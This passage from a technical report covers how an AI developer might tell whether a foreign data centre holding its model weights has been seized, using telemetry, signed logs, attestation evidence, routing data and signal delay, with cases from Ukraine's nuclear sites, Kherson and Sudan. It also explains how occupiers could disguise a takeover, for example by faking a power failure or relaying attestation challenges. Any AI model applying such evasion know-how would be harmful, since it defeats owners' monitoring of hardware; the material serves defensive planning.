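| **Satellite link** | Works while its battery lasts | Works | Stops without a known fault |
| **Operator's status feed** | Reports a power fault | Reports a network fault | Stops, or gives a cause that the sensors contradict |
| **When contact returns** | The servers have restarted and need keys | The servers have run without a break | Some logs are missing, or some servers have restarted without explanation |

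Contradictions between channels are more informative than silence on any one of them. If the operator reports a power failure while the sensors show steady voltage, somebody is mistaken or lying. The operator may only be slow to report the real cause, as Amazon was in March when it described a drone strike as a power issue for five hours. Some channels are also easier for an occupier to falsify than others. Writing a false status report takes a few minutes and a heater can easily distort a temperature reading, but forging a signed heartbeat requires the server's hardware key.

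Careful occupiers can make lost telemetry look innocent. If they cut the fibre and leave the satellite link alone, the outage looks like an ordinary fibre cut to the developer. A real power failure would erase the decrypted weights, so occupiers who want the weights can only fake a power failure. The developer may discover this later, because a reboot counter in the attestation evidence would show no restart.

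### Reviewing a gap afterwards

A server that has lost its connection can keep recording its own state. If it signs and stores those records, the developer can review that period once contact returns.

Each entry in such a log has a sequence number, the time since the last restart, the readings the developer wants, and a hash of the previous entry. The server signs each entry with its hardware key. The hashes link the entries, so nobody can alter or remove an old one without breaking the chain from there on. When contact returns, the developer checks that the first stored entry follows from the last one it received before the silence, that no number is missing, and that every signature is valid.

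An unbroken log is good evidence that the server ran throughout the gap in telemetry, as far as its sensors could measure. If the case has a switch that registers opening, the log can also show that nobody opened it in the usual way. But a server without power writes nothing, a full disk may overwrite the oldest entries, and an attacker who extracts the signing key can forge the log. A missing log is also ambiguous, because disks fail for ordinary reasons.

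The developer also gets the log only after the gap has ended. The log can help the developer decide whether to let a site back in, but it cannot speed up detection.

### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya

The best-documented case of remote monitoring during a takeover comes from Ukraine's nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a task it calls safeguards. Its cameras and other instruments at all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants send data to its Vienna headquarters in real time. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (April 2022) explains that inspectors can visit less often because they can check this data for unannounced removals of material.

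Like the developer, the agency relied on its own instruments in distant buildings that others ran. But it had no key to withhold, and it learned of the takeovers from people rather than from those instruments. At 6:41 a.m. on 24 February 2022, its emergency manager heard that Ukraine's nuclear regulator had reported Russian troops at Chornobyl, the site of the 1986 accident. The next day Ukraine formally reported that it had lost control of the nuclear material there, and on 4 March it reported the same about Zaporizhzhya, according to the IAEA's second summary of the war (2022).

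The safeguards data from Chornobyl stopped on 27 February, three days after the seizure. On the same day, a missile cut off the radiation monitoring around a radioactive-waste store in Kyiv, which stayed under Ukrainian control. The Kyiv monitoring was working again a day later, but Chornobyl's data stayed off for two months.

The IAEA did not publish a definite cause for the loss of data from Chornobyl. A power failure does not explain it, because the data stopped ten days before the site lost its grid supply on 9 March. The supply returned on 14 March, but the IAEA's *Update 23* (2022) reported that the data was still missing two days later.

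The regulator's contact with the staff failed separately. The IAEA reported that by 6 March the regulator could reach them only by e-mail, and that on 10 March it lost e-mail contact too, although it still received news through the plant's senior managers off site.

Russian forces withdrew from Chornobyl on 31 March, but the data didn't return until IAEA technicians visited on 26 and 27 April, upgraded the equipment and set up a satellite link. For almost four weeks, the site was back under Ukrainian control but its data was still missing. A developer in the same position could not have inferred how long the occupation lasted from how long the data was missing.

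The IAEA's publications date the loss of data from Chornobyl differently. *Update 15* (2022) first announced the loss, on Tuesday 8 March according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times, *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022). The next day, the agency wrote of a loss "in recent days". In June, *Update 80* (2022) implied that the data had stopped when Russian forces arrived on 24 February.

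The April report specifies 27 February, which is the best date to use. The June wording is probably loose, since it was mainly about a separate network of radiation detectors around Chornobyl that did stop on 24 February. The early March dates are when the agency told the public, at least nine days after the loss. The agency has not said when its own staff noticed.

The April report also dates the regulator's loss of contact with the site to about three weeks after the seizure. The updates written at the time date it to 10 March, two weeks after the seizure, and are more reliable on this point.

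The data returned in stages, so there is more than one date for its return. On 5 May the agency reported that transmission was fully restored at all but one facility, according to Lokmat Times' *IAEA says restored remote transfer of safeguards data from Chornobyl NPP*. It announced that restoration was complete on 11 May, according to the date on its own post as reproduced by Republic World (2022), although Modern Power Systems (2022) dates the statement to 9 May.

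Russian forces took the six-reactor Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant on 4 March, and its Ukrainian staff went on running it. A day later the regulator could still reach them, although one of two telephone lines had failed, according to IAEA's *Update 12* (2022). By 6 March the telephone lines, e-mail and fax had all failed, leaving only a poor mobile connection. IAEA's *Update 13* (2022) records Ukraine's report that the Russian forces had switched off the internet and some mobile networks, and that the plant's managers now needed the Russian commander's approval for every action.

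On 9 March the agency announced that it had also lost the safeguards data from Zaporizhzhya. Reactors there were still producing electricity, so a general power failure was not the reason. IAEA's *Update 16* (2022) says the reason was not immediately clear, and nobody has shown that the troops cut the data link deliberately. The sequence does look like a staged disconnection, since the voice lines went down first and the instrument data stopped within days. The instruments could store data locally, but the agency didn't know how much storage they had or whether they were still working.

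Two days later the data was flowing again. Russian forces still held the plant, and their commander still had authority over its managers.

The link then failed twice more, from 30 May to 12 June and from 25 June to 1 July. IAEA technicians attributed the second failure to a disruption of the plant's communication systems, according to the IAEA's *Update 84* (2022). The agency worked with the plant's Ukrainian operator to restore the link each time. After the first gap, the IAEA announced that it had downloaded the stored camera images for its inspectors to review, and it later confirmed that it had recovered the data for the whole period.

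Sites that Russia never occupied also lost monitoring data. Data from the South Ukraine plant was intermittent on 11 March and stopped briefly over a weekend that spring, until IAEA experts and the operator restored it remotely. At a waste store in Dnipro, a damaged cable cut off the regulator's video feed for a week. A research institute in Kharkiv, however, stayed in regular contact with the authorities even though shelling cut off its electricity.

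The table sets the main episodes at the three power-plant sites side by side.

| Site and period in 2022 | In control | Safeguards data | Published cause of any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl, 24–26 February | Russian forces | Arriving | None needed |
| Chornobyl, 27 February–31 March | Russian forces | Lost | None |
| Chornobyl, 1 to about 26 April | Ukraine | Lost | None; new equipment restored it |
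| Chornobyl, late June | Ukraine | Partly lost | Probably faulty safeguards equipment |
| Zaporizhzhya, days before 9 March to 11 March | Russian forces | Lost | Unclear at the time |
| Zaporizhzhya, mid-March to 29 May | Russian forces | Arriving, apart from possible short gaps | None needed |
| Zaporizhzhya, 30 May–12 June | Russian forces | Lost | "Technical interruption" |
| Zaporizhzhya, 25 June–1 July | Russian forces | Lost | Disruption of the plant's communications |
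| South Ukraine, a weekend in spring | Ukraine | Briefly lost | None |

Between the seizure of Zaporizhzhya on 4 March and 1 July, the three dated gaps in the data account for at most 26 of 119 days. An alarm that responded only to missing data would have been silent for more than three-quarters of that time, even though an army occupied the plant. It would also have gone off at the South Ukraine plant, where control never changed.

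The losses were still somewhat informative. In the first weeks of the war, the two occupied sites lost their data for days or months, while the IAEA kept receiving data from the three unoccupied plants with only short interruptions. It would be unwise to turn this difference into a likelihood ratio, because there were so few sites and several were close to fighting. In September the agency recommended redundant channels for Zaporizhzhya, including internet or satellite connections, in a report to its governing board also titled *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022).

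Even complete data did not replace a visit to Zaporizhzhya. Inspectors had to see the fuel in two refuelled reactors before the operator could close them, and those checks were overdue by mid-July. They also had to examine the seals on spent-fuel casks in person, because nobody can read those seals remotely. They did both on a mission that ended on 3 September, six months after the seizure.

A developer would have a harder time closing such a gap than the inspectors at Chornobyl, who could verify in April that the nuclear material was still there. Someone can copy model weights without removing them, so a developer could recover every log, inspect every server and find the encrypted files intact, and still not know whether a copy had left the site while telemetry was lost.

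## What a change in attestation evidence shows

Each time a machine at the foreign site restarts, it must send attestation evidence to get the key it needs. This evidence, like a signed heartbeat, is hard to forge. A developer that keeps all of it can compare a machine's new evidence with its last and see what changed while the site was out of contact.

The key service checks the machine's hashes against the list of approved versions, not against the machine's past evidence, so a server with approved software and a newly installed GPU still gets its key. To notice the new GPU, the developer needs a separate record of each machine's past evidence.

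### Where the evidence comes from

An AI server can produce evidence from its processor, its GPUs and a small security chip on its main board. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that turn a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a physical server) into a trusted execution environment. The operator starts and stops virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor. NVIDIA's recent GPUs also have a protected mode and sign their own reports. The security chip, called a trusted platform module or TPM, signs records of what the server loaded at startup and counts its restarts.

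The developer has to combine these reports or use a service that does. *Remote Attestation*, by the language model developer Cohere, describes two arrangements that the company offers to customers of its hosted service. With AMD processors, a program on the customer's premises checks the processor's report and uses NVIDIA's verification service for the GPU. With Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts only a few minutes. Xia and Yu (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for the combined results of Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, but the proposal is still a draft.

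According to AMD's specification, the processor's firmware supplies the chip's identity and the software measurement in an attestation report. The virtual machine supplies 64 bytes of its own data, and the hypervisor supplies another 32. After a takeover, the occupiers control the hypervisor, so the developer should give no weight to those 32 bytes.

The hypervisor can also request a report without involving the virtual machine. That report has a valid signature, but it contains zeros where the virtual machine's data would be. The developer should therefore accept only reports that the virtual machine itself requested.

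### Chip identity

AMD's report includes an identifier unique to the processor, though the operator can configure the server to replace it with zeros. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists each GPU's hardware model and unique device identifier. A developer can use these identifiers to keep an inventory of every processor and GPU at the site and check whether each one reappears after an outage.

The signing key is a poor substitute for the chip's identifier. The processor derives its key from a secret in the chip and from the versions of its firmware and microcode, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains. A firmware update therefore gives the same chip a new key, and a developer that recognised chips by their keys would mistake a routine update for the installation of new processors. AMD's chips can also sign with a key that the operator loads instead of one derived from the chip's secret.

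After a restart, the operator's software may also start a virtual machine on a different server, so the virtual machine's report identifies a different processor even though no one has replaced any hardware. The developer should therefore compare the whole set of chips on the site before and after the outage. A chip that wasn't in the earlier set needs an explanation, but it is normal for a known chip to appear in a different virtual machine's report.

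A TPM can prove its own identity but not which server it is in. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, does not specify how to show that a genuine TPM is in the expected device. It refers readers to platform certificates, which link a TPM to a particular machine. A developer should collect these certificates when the servers are delivered, because it would have less reason to trust ones that the operator produced after an outage.

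### Firmware, software and debugging

AMD's report gives several version numbers for the processor's firmware. The current version is the one installed, and the committed version is the oldest one the processor will still accept. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that the operator's software can commit the current version, which blocks a return to anything earlier. The hypervisor can set another number, the reported version, to anything up to the current version. If only the reported version falls, someone has changed a setting and the firmware is still the same.

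The report also includes the firmware version from when the virtual machine started. AMD's firmware can change while the server is running, so a difference between that version and the current one shows that somebody updated it without a restart. Such an update would be an important finding after an outage in which the servers supposedly ran undisturbed behind a cut cable.

On Intel's processors, firmware called the TDX module manages protected virtual machines. The *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a security version number for this module. According to the cloud company Phala, the evidence also includes a hash of the module, so the developer can check the code as well as its version number.

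The software measurement is a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the measurement shows that something changed but not what. But the developer wrote or approved the software and knows when it last released a new version, so it needs the operator's records less to interpret a change in this measurement than a change in any other part of the evidence. AMD's processor calculates the measurement only once, at launch, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw in the running software.

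Debugging features let engineers look inside a program to find faults, which defeats the purpose of a protected machine. AMD's firmware can decrypt a virtual machine's memory for debugging if the policy set at launch permits it, and the attestation report includes that policy. Intel's TDX evidence includes a debug flag. In describing its older SGX technology, Intel warns that other software can read the memory of a debug-enabled environment and that nobody should trust one with a secret. A test machine may legitimately have debugging on, but the developer should still refuse it a key for production weights.

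### The random challenge

Before it accepts evidence, the developer sends the machine a long random number, often called a nonce. The virtual machine puts this number, usually combined with the public key it just created, into the 64 bytes of the report that it can fill, and the processor signs the report. The GPU's report has its own field for a nonce. If the developer finds the number it just sent in a report, the chip must have signed that report after the number was sent.

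The challenge is the one field that should differ in every report. It rules out recorded reports, just as a fresh number does for heartbeats. But it doesn't show who delivered it to the chip, so occupiers can pass it to an unaltered server and return the genuine answer.

### Restarts and the clock

The TPM's reset counter rises by one each time the chip starts up without its previous state, as it does after a power cut. Signed TPM evidence includes this counter. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives an example of why the counter is needed. A machine proves that it is running trusted software, switches to untrusted software, carries out a transaction, restarts, and proves again that it is running trusted software. The two proofs look identical except for the counter, which shows that the machine restarted between them.

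A second counter counts events such as waking from sleep and returns to zero at every reset. With some signing keys, the TPM adds a fixed secret number to both counters to protect the owner's privacy. The developer then can't see the machine's total number of restarts, but can still see how much each counter changed between two reports signed with the same key.

The TPM also has a clock that counts the milliseconds it has had power. Software can set the clock forward but cannot set it back unless someone clears the TPM. The chip may save the reading as rarely as once every 70 minutes, so an abrupt power cut can lose up to that much time. A separate timer restarts from zero at each startup. The tpm2_gettime command, documented by Arch Linux, returns a signed copy of the clock and timer readings.

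The reset counter, startup timer, and clock together give a rough timeline of the outage. Suppose a server last reported at noon and next reports at 6 p.m. Its reset counter has risen by one, its startup timer reads 20 minutes, and its clock has advanced by 50 minutes since noon. The server therefore started at 5:40 p.m. The clock's other 30 minutes came before the power cut, but the clock may have lost up to 70 minutes when the power failed, so the failure must have happened between 12:30 and 1:40 p.m. The developer can compare these times with the operator's account and the building's voltage sensors.

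This works only if the developer reads the clock early. The Trusted Computing Group expects software to set the clock forward after a startup to make up for lost time, and the 50 minutes would then become six hours. The clock's rate may also be wrong by up to 15%. The reading has to come from the server's physical TPM, because many virtual machines have a simulated TPM whose counters follow the virtual machine instead of the building's power.

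The TPM also marks its clock reading as "safe" when it has certainly never reported a later time. The reset counter is a better basis for an alarm than this flag. In *tpm2_quote and "safe"* (2018), a post on the tpm2 mailing list, Ian Oliver described servers whose flag changed between reports five minutes apart, although as far as he could tell they had not restarted or gone to sleep.

Attestation evidence depends on the TPM's own firmware. Until the specification changed in 2025, users had no cryptographic way to check which firmware version a TPM was running, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025). Servers with older TPMs still lack that check.

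AMD's report also has an identifier that lasts only as long as one virtual machine. If this identifier and the TPM's reset counter are both unchanged, the same virtual machine has been running on the server throughout, which contradicts any claim that the server lost power.

### How to read each change

The table is a starting point for interpreting a change in one machine's attestation evidence. A change in a single field is not enough to identify a takeover.

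| Change since the last report | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New processor or GPU identity | A repair | Someone has substituted hardware | Look for the part in the repair records and the list of spares |
| Processor identity replaced by zeros | A new masking setting | Someone is hiding which servers are in use | Have the operator unmask it before releasing a key |
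| Newer firmware | A routine update | Someone else is now maintaining the servers | Check the maker's releases and the maintenance calendar |
| Older firmware | A failed update | Someone has restored a version with a known flaw | Withhold the key until the operator explains it |
| New software measurement | The developer's own release, or a new configuration | Someone has started a different program | Refuse the key unless the developer approved the change |
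| Debugging switched on | Testing or fault-finding | Someone wants to read the memory | Refuse the key in every case |
| Old or wrong random challenge | A delayed answer to an earlier challenge | Someone is replaying an old report | Send a new challenge, and investigate if the error repeats |
| Reset counter higher by one | A power cut, crash or planned restart | Someone has restarted or moved the server | Compare the time with the power records |
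| Reset counter and clock back near zero | A technician has cleared the TPM | Someone is hiding earlier restarts | Treat the server as new and have it inspected |
| Only the challenge differs | The servers kept running during a network fault | The servers kept running during a takeover | Draw no conclusion about who is in control |

### Missing, failed and changed evidence

Evidence is missing when the developer receives nothing it can check. The usual cause is a cut cable or a dead server, but a third party can also be at fault. For example, Intel's verification service passes GPU evidence on to NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's returns an error instead of a token, and the developer's challenge may expire in the meantime. A healthy site in Abu Dhabi would then appear unable to attest. The developer can recognise this case because its sites at home that use the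 same service would lose their evidence at the same time.

Evidence has failed if it arrives but does not pass verification. The signature may be invalid, the challenge may be wrong, or the measurements may not match the manufacturer's reference values. Such failures can have ordinary causes. For example, a repair process for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and older NVIDIA drivers report a mismatch. NVIDIA says these failures result from the repair and are not a security vulnerability. Drivers from version r550.127.05 onward accept the repaired GPUs.

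When a report contains the wrong challenge, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to try again and report the problem if it persists. A developer can sensibly do the same, as long as it refuses the key in the meantime and records the first failure. One wrong report followed by a right one suggests a delay, while wrong reports from half the servers in a hall suggest that somebody or something between those servers and the developer is sending the wrong reports.

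Changed evidence passes verification but differs from the last report, for example because the machine has a new GPU with approved firmware. This is the only one of these cases in which the machine may receive a key, so the developer has to decide in advance which changes should stop the key's release.

Poorly designed monitoring can blur these results. Suppose an Intel server returns after an outage with a genuine but unapproved firmware version. In Cohere's arrangement, Intel's service issues no token when the evidence doesn't match the policy, so the developer would see missing evidence. Intel explains that the service can also issue tokens that list matched and unmatched policies separately. A developer that received one would see genuine evidence with an unexpected version. If its monitoring screen showed only "pass" and "fail", the developer would see only "fail" for the same server.

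The developer should therefore keep the raw report and the exact error for every attempt. NVIDIA's software makes this fairly easy, since NVIDIA lists separate return codes for a wrong challenge, an invalid signature, a version mismatch and an error in the verification service.

Failed evidence may be a weaker sign of a careful takeover than changed evidence, though it looks more alarming. Occupiers who want keys would do better to leave a server alone than to alter it so that it fails the check.

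### A thousand machines after six hours

A hypothetical site has 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs. The developer loses contact for six hours, and the operator blames a power failure. When contact returns, all the servers pass verification and every reset counter has risen. On 990 servers the counter is one higher and nothing else has changed. Of the other ten, seven have a GPU the developer has never seen before, and three have an unexpected firmware version.

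The developer starts with the 990 servers, using their TPM clocks to estimate when each one lost power and restarted. It then compares those times with the voltage sensor readings and the generator log. If the servers in each hall stopped together and restarted as the electricity returned, the power failure explains the restarts. A server in the same hall with an unchanged counter would be more suspicious than any of the 990, because somebody must have kept it powered while the servers around it lost electricity.

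Seven new GPUs are more than would normally appear in six hours. At the rate of hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 8,000 GPUs would have about three faults a day, or fewer than one in six hours, and not every fault requires a new part. But a power cut can make weak parts fail, and technicians may use the downtime to catch up on repairs. The operator's repair records list six replacements, with device identifiers that match six of the new GPUs, but contain no record of the seventh.

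The developer can check the firmware against values the manufacturers publish. According to the IETF, NVIDIA runs a public service that lists reference values by version for its GPU drivers and firmware, network cards and switches. The GPU firmware on two of the three servers is on this list. The release notes describe it as a routine update from the previous week, and the maintenance calendar shows that the operator planned to try it on those two servers first.

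The third server has older AMD processor firmware than before. The processor's identity is the same, so nobody has replaced the chip. The current version has fallen along with the reported one, so someone did install older firmware. The committed version was lower still, so the processor would not have blocked the installation. The operator says a technician restored the old version after the new one failed to start. That could be true, but the release notes can't confirm it.

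| Evidence after the outage | Servers | Explained | What explains them | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One restart and no other change | 990 | 990 | Power records and TPM clocks | 0 |
| New GPU identity | 7 | 6 | Repair records | 1 |
| Unexpected firmware version | 3 | 2 | Release notes and maintenance calendar | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **998** | | **2** |

The two remaining servers should get no keys until someone the developer trusts has inspected them. They are only weak evidence that the whole site has changed hands, since repair records have gaps everywhere and technicians do restore old firmware. But if somebody tampered with individual servers during the outage, these two are the obvious ones to check.

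The explanation for the other 998 is only as reliable as the repair records. The operator wrote those records, and anyone who controlled the operator could have had them written to match. Records that the developer held before the outage are much stronger evidence. If the developer receives the identity of every spare GPU when the part arrives at the site, it can check whether the six new ones came from the site's spares. The developer can use NVIDIA's list to confirm that NVIDIA issued a firmware version, but not to find out who installed it.

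A seizure may not produce any odd servers. Soldiers could cut the power, occupy the building, restore the power six hours later and order the technicians to restart all 1,000 servers. Each server would then show one restart and no other change, so there would be fewer irregularities than in the example.

### What clean evidence leaves out

Attestation evidence describes chips and software. It doesn't show who is in the building, who gives the staff their orders, or where the machine is. AMD's report has no field for location, and a processor keeps its identity if someone unplugs the server and moves it to another city. The move would add one to the reset counter, as a power cut would. The developer needs separate proof of location, for example from the time signals take to reach the server and return.

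The evidence also does not identify the people who use the model. An approved program answers whatever requests reach it. In the arrangement that NVIDIA describes, the organisation whose data the model processes decides who may send requests and what happens to the answers. New controllers of that organisation or its network could use the model for their own purposes without touching the weights or changing a measurement. A developer that routes all requests through its own servers could notice the change in traffic, but the attestation evidence would not help it do so.

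Attestation also gives no protection if the wrong people control the approved list. NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against a compromised key-release administrator or faulty software inside the protected machine. Cohere notes that any software running inside its own service's protected environment can read the customer's data. A matching measurement shows that a known program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is safe.

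Researchers have published physical attacks on these protected environments, so clean evidence is weaker when the people holding the hardware are hostile. Specialists in AI security think the hardware still needs work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's needs by importance, based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and research. Wider use of protected environments came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module designed specifically for model weights came eighth.

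A takeover that keeps the machines running can leave every field in the attestation report unchanged. If a ministry's engineers take control without restarting anything, the chips, firmware and software measurement stay the same, debugging stays off, and the reset counters don't change. The chips still answer a fresh challenge from the developer correctly.

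## What network measurements show from outside

Heartbeats and attestation evidence come from inside the facility, but the routes to it run through other companies' networks, and the developer can observe those routes from abroad without the operator's help. The developer can often see a route change within minutes, but can seldom tell from the change who caused it.

### How networks announce routes

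The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, using a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each neighbour adds its own number to the front of the announcement and passes it on, so a distant network receives a list of numbers, called a path, that leads to the block. A network that can no longer reach a block withdraws the announcement.

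A facility's upstream networks carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Suppose a facility belongs to network 500 and buys connections from networks 100 and 200. Every path to it from abroad ends in "100 500" or "200 500". If a path ending in "300 500" appears, the facility has a new upstream network.

The developer doesn't need access to any of these networks, because public collectors gather announcements from many of them. The research project Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) uses this data to count the visible address blocks of each country and network every five minutes, according to Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues in *Destination Unreachable* (2023). This method works best if the facility has its own address blocks. A cloud company may announce one large block for many buildings, and the public routes then stay the same when a single building goes offline.

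A route can also remain announced when nothing behind it is reachable. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that the country lost its internet services, but the BGP disconnections were brief and mostly affected IPv6, the newer of the two address systems. Routes can also be withdrawn for ordinary reasons. In its *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024), the web infrastructure company Cloudflare describes a Ukrainian provider whose announced IPv4 addresses fell to zero for six hours after a flood. A fibre cut did the same to Orange's network in Burkina Faso for about half an hour.

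An attacker can disrupt a company's routes without touching its machines. In January 2024 an intruder logged into Orange España's account at the European address registry and published false records of which networks could announce its addresses. Other carriers then rejected thousands of the company's genuine routes.

The developer can see the path that traffic takes by running a traceroute, which sends a series of packets, each allowed to pass one more router than the last. When a packet reaches its limit, the router there normally sends back an error message, so the program can list the routers in order and time their replies. The developer should run it from several countries, including the host country, because each starting point may use a different path. Some routers never reply, and replies may return by another route, so one odd trace means little.

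### What delay reveals about distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. A message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 km of separation:

greatest possible distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

*Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses this bound to test the claimed locations of machines that scan the internet. A claimed location is impossible if it lies outside the circle by more than a margin of 50 to 300 km, which allows for uncertainty about the measuring server's location.

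Suppose a developer keeps a measuring server, or landmark, in Dubai, about 130 km from its site in Abu Dhabi. If a machine replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of Dubai, so it cannot be in Riyadh or Tehran but could be in another Emirati city. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the machine could be anywhere within 4,000 km. It could be in Moscow, or it could be in Abu Dhabi with a busy router or a roundabout route delaying the reply.

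A short delay can rule out a distant location because no signal can travel faster than light. A long delay cannot rule out a nearby location, since occupiers can add delay. The developer therefore needs a landmark close to the site, so that a fast reply is strong evidence that the hardware is still nearby. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such measurements as typically very imprecise, but potentially very precise when the landmark is close.

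Several landmarks narrow the area to the overlap of their circles. In a test of this method on a cloud machine, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) accepted the true data-centre location and rejected nine of eleven false ones, but could not rule out the other two. A landmark's registered location can also be false. One of the 169 landmarks that responded showed a physically impossible delay for this reason.

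An ordinary reply doesn't identify the machine that sent it, so the developer has to time the chip's answer to an attestation challenge. Even then, thieves who moved a server could leave a relay in Abu Dhabi to pass the challenge on. The relay adds delay, but the developer must allow some slack for genuine replies that arrive late, and *5G CATS* (2026) calculates that each millisecond of slack lets an attacker keep the server about 100 km farther away by fibre without being detected.

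*5G CATS* also proposes giving each chip a short lease to compute, so that a missed check suspends its work only until it passes the next one. A system that erased the key after one failed check would disable some legitimate chips, because they sometimes respond late.

Location checks of this kind are close to practical use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that developers of the method have tested a basic version on NVIDIA's H100, and that NVIDIA has confirmed it is working on its own version. But these checks test only whether the hardware has moved, so a server in a seized building still passes if it stays in its rack.

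### Kherson, April to June 2022

The best-documented case of internet routes changing under occupation involves ordinary providers in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russian forces took the city early in the 2022 invasion, but Madory (2022) reports in *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan* that its internet service was largely uninterrupted for about two months afterwards. A developer watching only the routes during those months would have had no reason to suspect an occupation.

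| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April, 16:12 | Service in and around the city stops. |
| 1 May, 16:02 | The provider Khersontelecom returns through Miranda, a Russian-run network in Crimea. |
| 2 May, 16:15 | A second provider, Brok-X, returns through Miranda. |
| 4 May | Service returns across the city through Ukrainian networks, and both providers leave Miranda. |
| 30 May, 14:43 | A second city-wide outage cuts the links to other Ukrainian networks. |
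| Early June | Every Kherson network is either offline or connected through Miranda. |

The switch was clearly visible in public routing data. On 28 April, one path to Khersontelecom was "12883 47598", in which 47598 is Khersontelecom and 12883 is a Ukrainian upstream network. On 1 May, a path was "1299 12389 201776 47598", which took traffic from the international carrier Arelion through Russia's Rostelecom and then Miranda to Khersontelecom.

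Tomé and Belson (2022) confirmed the change from traffic data in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*. The route a request takes determines which Cloudflare data centre receives it. Requests from Khersontelecom had gone to Kyiv and Frankfurt, but from 1 May they went to Moscow. They switched back to Kyiv and Frankfurt at around 06:00 UTC on 4 May. A developer could watch for a similar shift in where a facility's connections enter the developer's network.

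Accounts differed on who had made the switch. Khersontelecom's owner wrote on Facebook that everything had failed on 30 April and that he had no choice but to turn on Miranda's circuit. The head of Ukraine's communications security service said the occupiers had connected Ukrainian users to the Russian network. Ukrainian officials attributed the blackout to broken fibre trunk lines and operators' equipment being disconnected from power. The network path would have looked the same whether the owner chose Miranda freely, under pressure or at gunpoint.

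The providers returned to Ukrainian routes on 4 May while Kherson was still occupied, so the return did not mean that Ukraine had regained control. A developer who treated a site as safe once its usual upstream networks reappeared would have cleared these providers less than four weeks before the second switch.

The delays changed along with the paths. In *Ukraine's Wartime Internet from the Inside*, Madory used traceroutes from a research server in Kyiv to Ukrcom, another Kherson provider. In January 2022, a trace took about 12 milliseconds. On 13 June, the path ran from Kyiv through Vienna, Frankfurt, Moscow and Simferopol in Crimea, and the last router to reply took about 96 milliseconds. In December, after Ukraine had recaptured Kherson, the delay was 10 milliseconds.

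Kherson is about 450 km from Kyiv. The January delay was consistent with equipment within about 1,200 km of Kyiv, and the June delay with equipment up to 9,600 km away. Both ranges include Kherson, so the longer delay was good evidence that traffic was taking a new path, but not that the equipment had moved. Individual readings were also noisy. In the June trace, one router replied in 64 milliseconds, while the next, farther along the path, replied in 47.

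A similar jump can occur with no change of control. Russian-backed forces already held Luhansk when delays from Kyiv rose from 35 to 70 milliseconds on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. Traffic that had gone directly to Russia through Kharkiv now went through Frankfurt. Madory could not be sure whether the direct link had failed or somebody had disabled it, but he suggests that a Ukrainian carrier may have closed it to defend against cyberattacks.

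An earlier case came closer to the seizure of a single company. On 24 September 2014, Ukraine's Ukrtelecom reported that its assets in Sevastopol, in annexed Crimea, had been forcibly seized and handed to a new firm, Sevastopol Telecom. The new firm's network number first appeared in the global routes the same day. The routes supported Ukrtelecom's report, but a new network number alone could also have resulted from an ordinary sale.

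Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues found in *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering* that companies began leaving exchanges in Ukraine and Russia, where networks connect, months before the invasion. Their data came at three-month intervals, so it is better suited to revising a general estimate of risk than to raising an alarm.

Around the time of the invasion of Ukraine, Cloudflare set an unusually close precedent for how an AI developer might handle its encryption keys. It removed customers' keys from its data centres in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus and served those customers from safer sites. It also set the machines that remained to disable themselves if they lost power or their connection. This safeguard works regardless of why contact was lost, as does a program that discards its key at set times.

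### Sudan, February 2024

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, reportedly seized data centres that ran telephone and internet services rather than AI models. On the first day of the war, the RSF took control of central Khartoum, where the country's three main telecom companies had their data centres, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan* (2024).

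According to Radio Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question* (2023), the RSF released a video in early December saying it held the data centre of Sudatel, the state-owned company that trades as Sudani. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) dates the seizure to April. On either date, the RSF had held the data centre for at least about two months before the blackout.

Sudatel and MTN Sudan lost their connections on Friday 2 February 2024. Cloudflare's data put the start at 4:15 p.m. local time and IODA's at about 4:30, according to a coalition statement published by Global Voices (2024). According to the Internet Society, they had 53% and 21% of the market. The third company, Zain, failed intermittently and then lost most of its traffic on 6 or 7 February.

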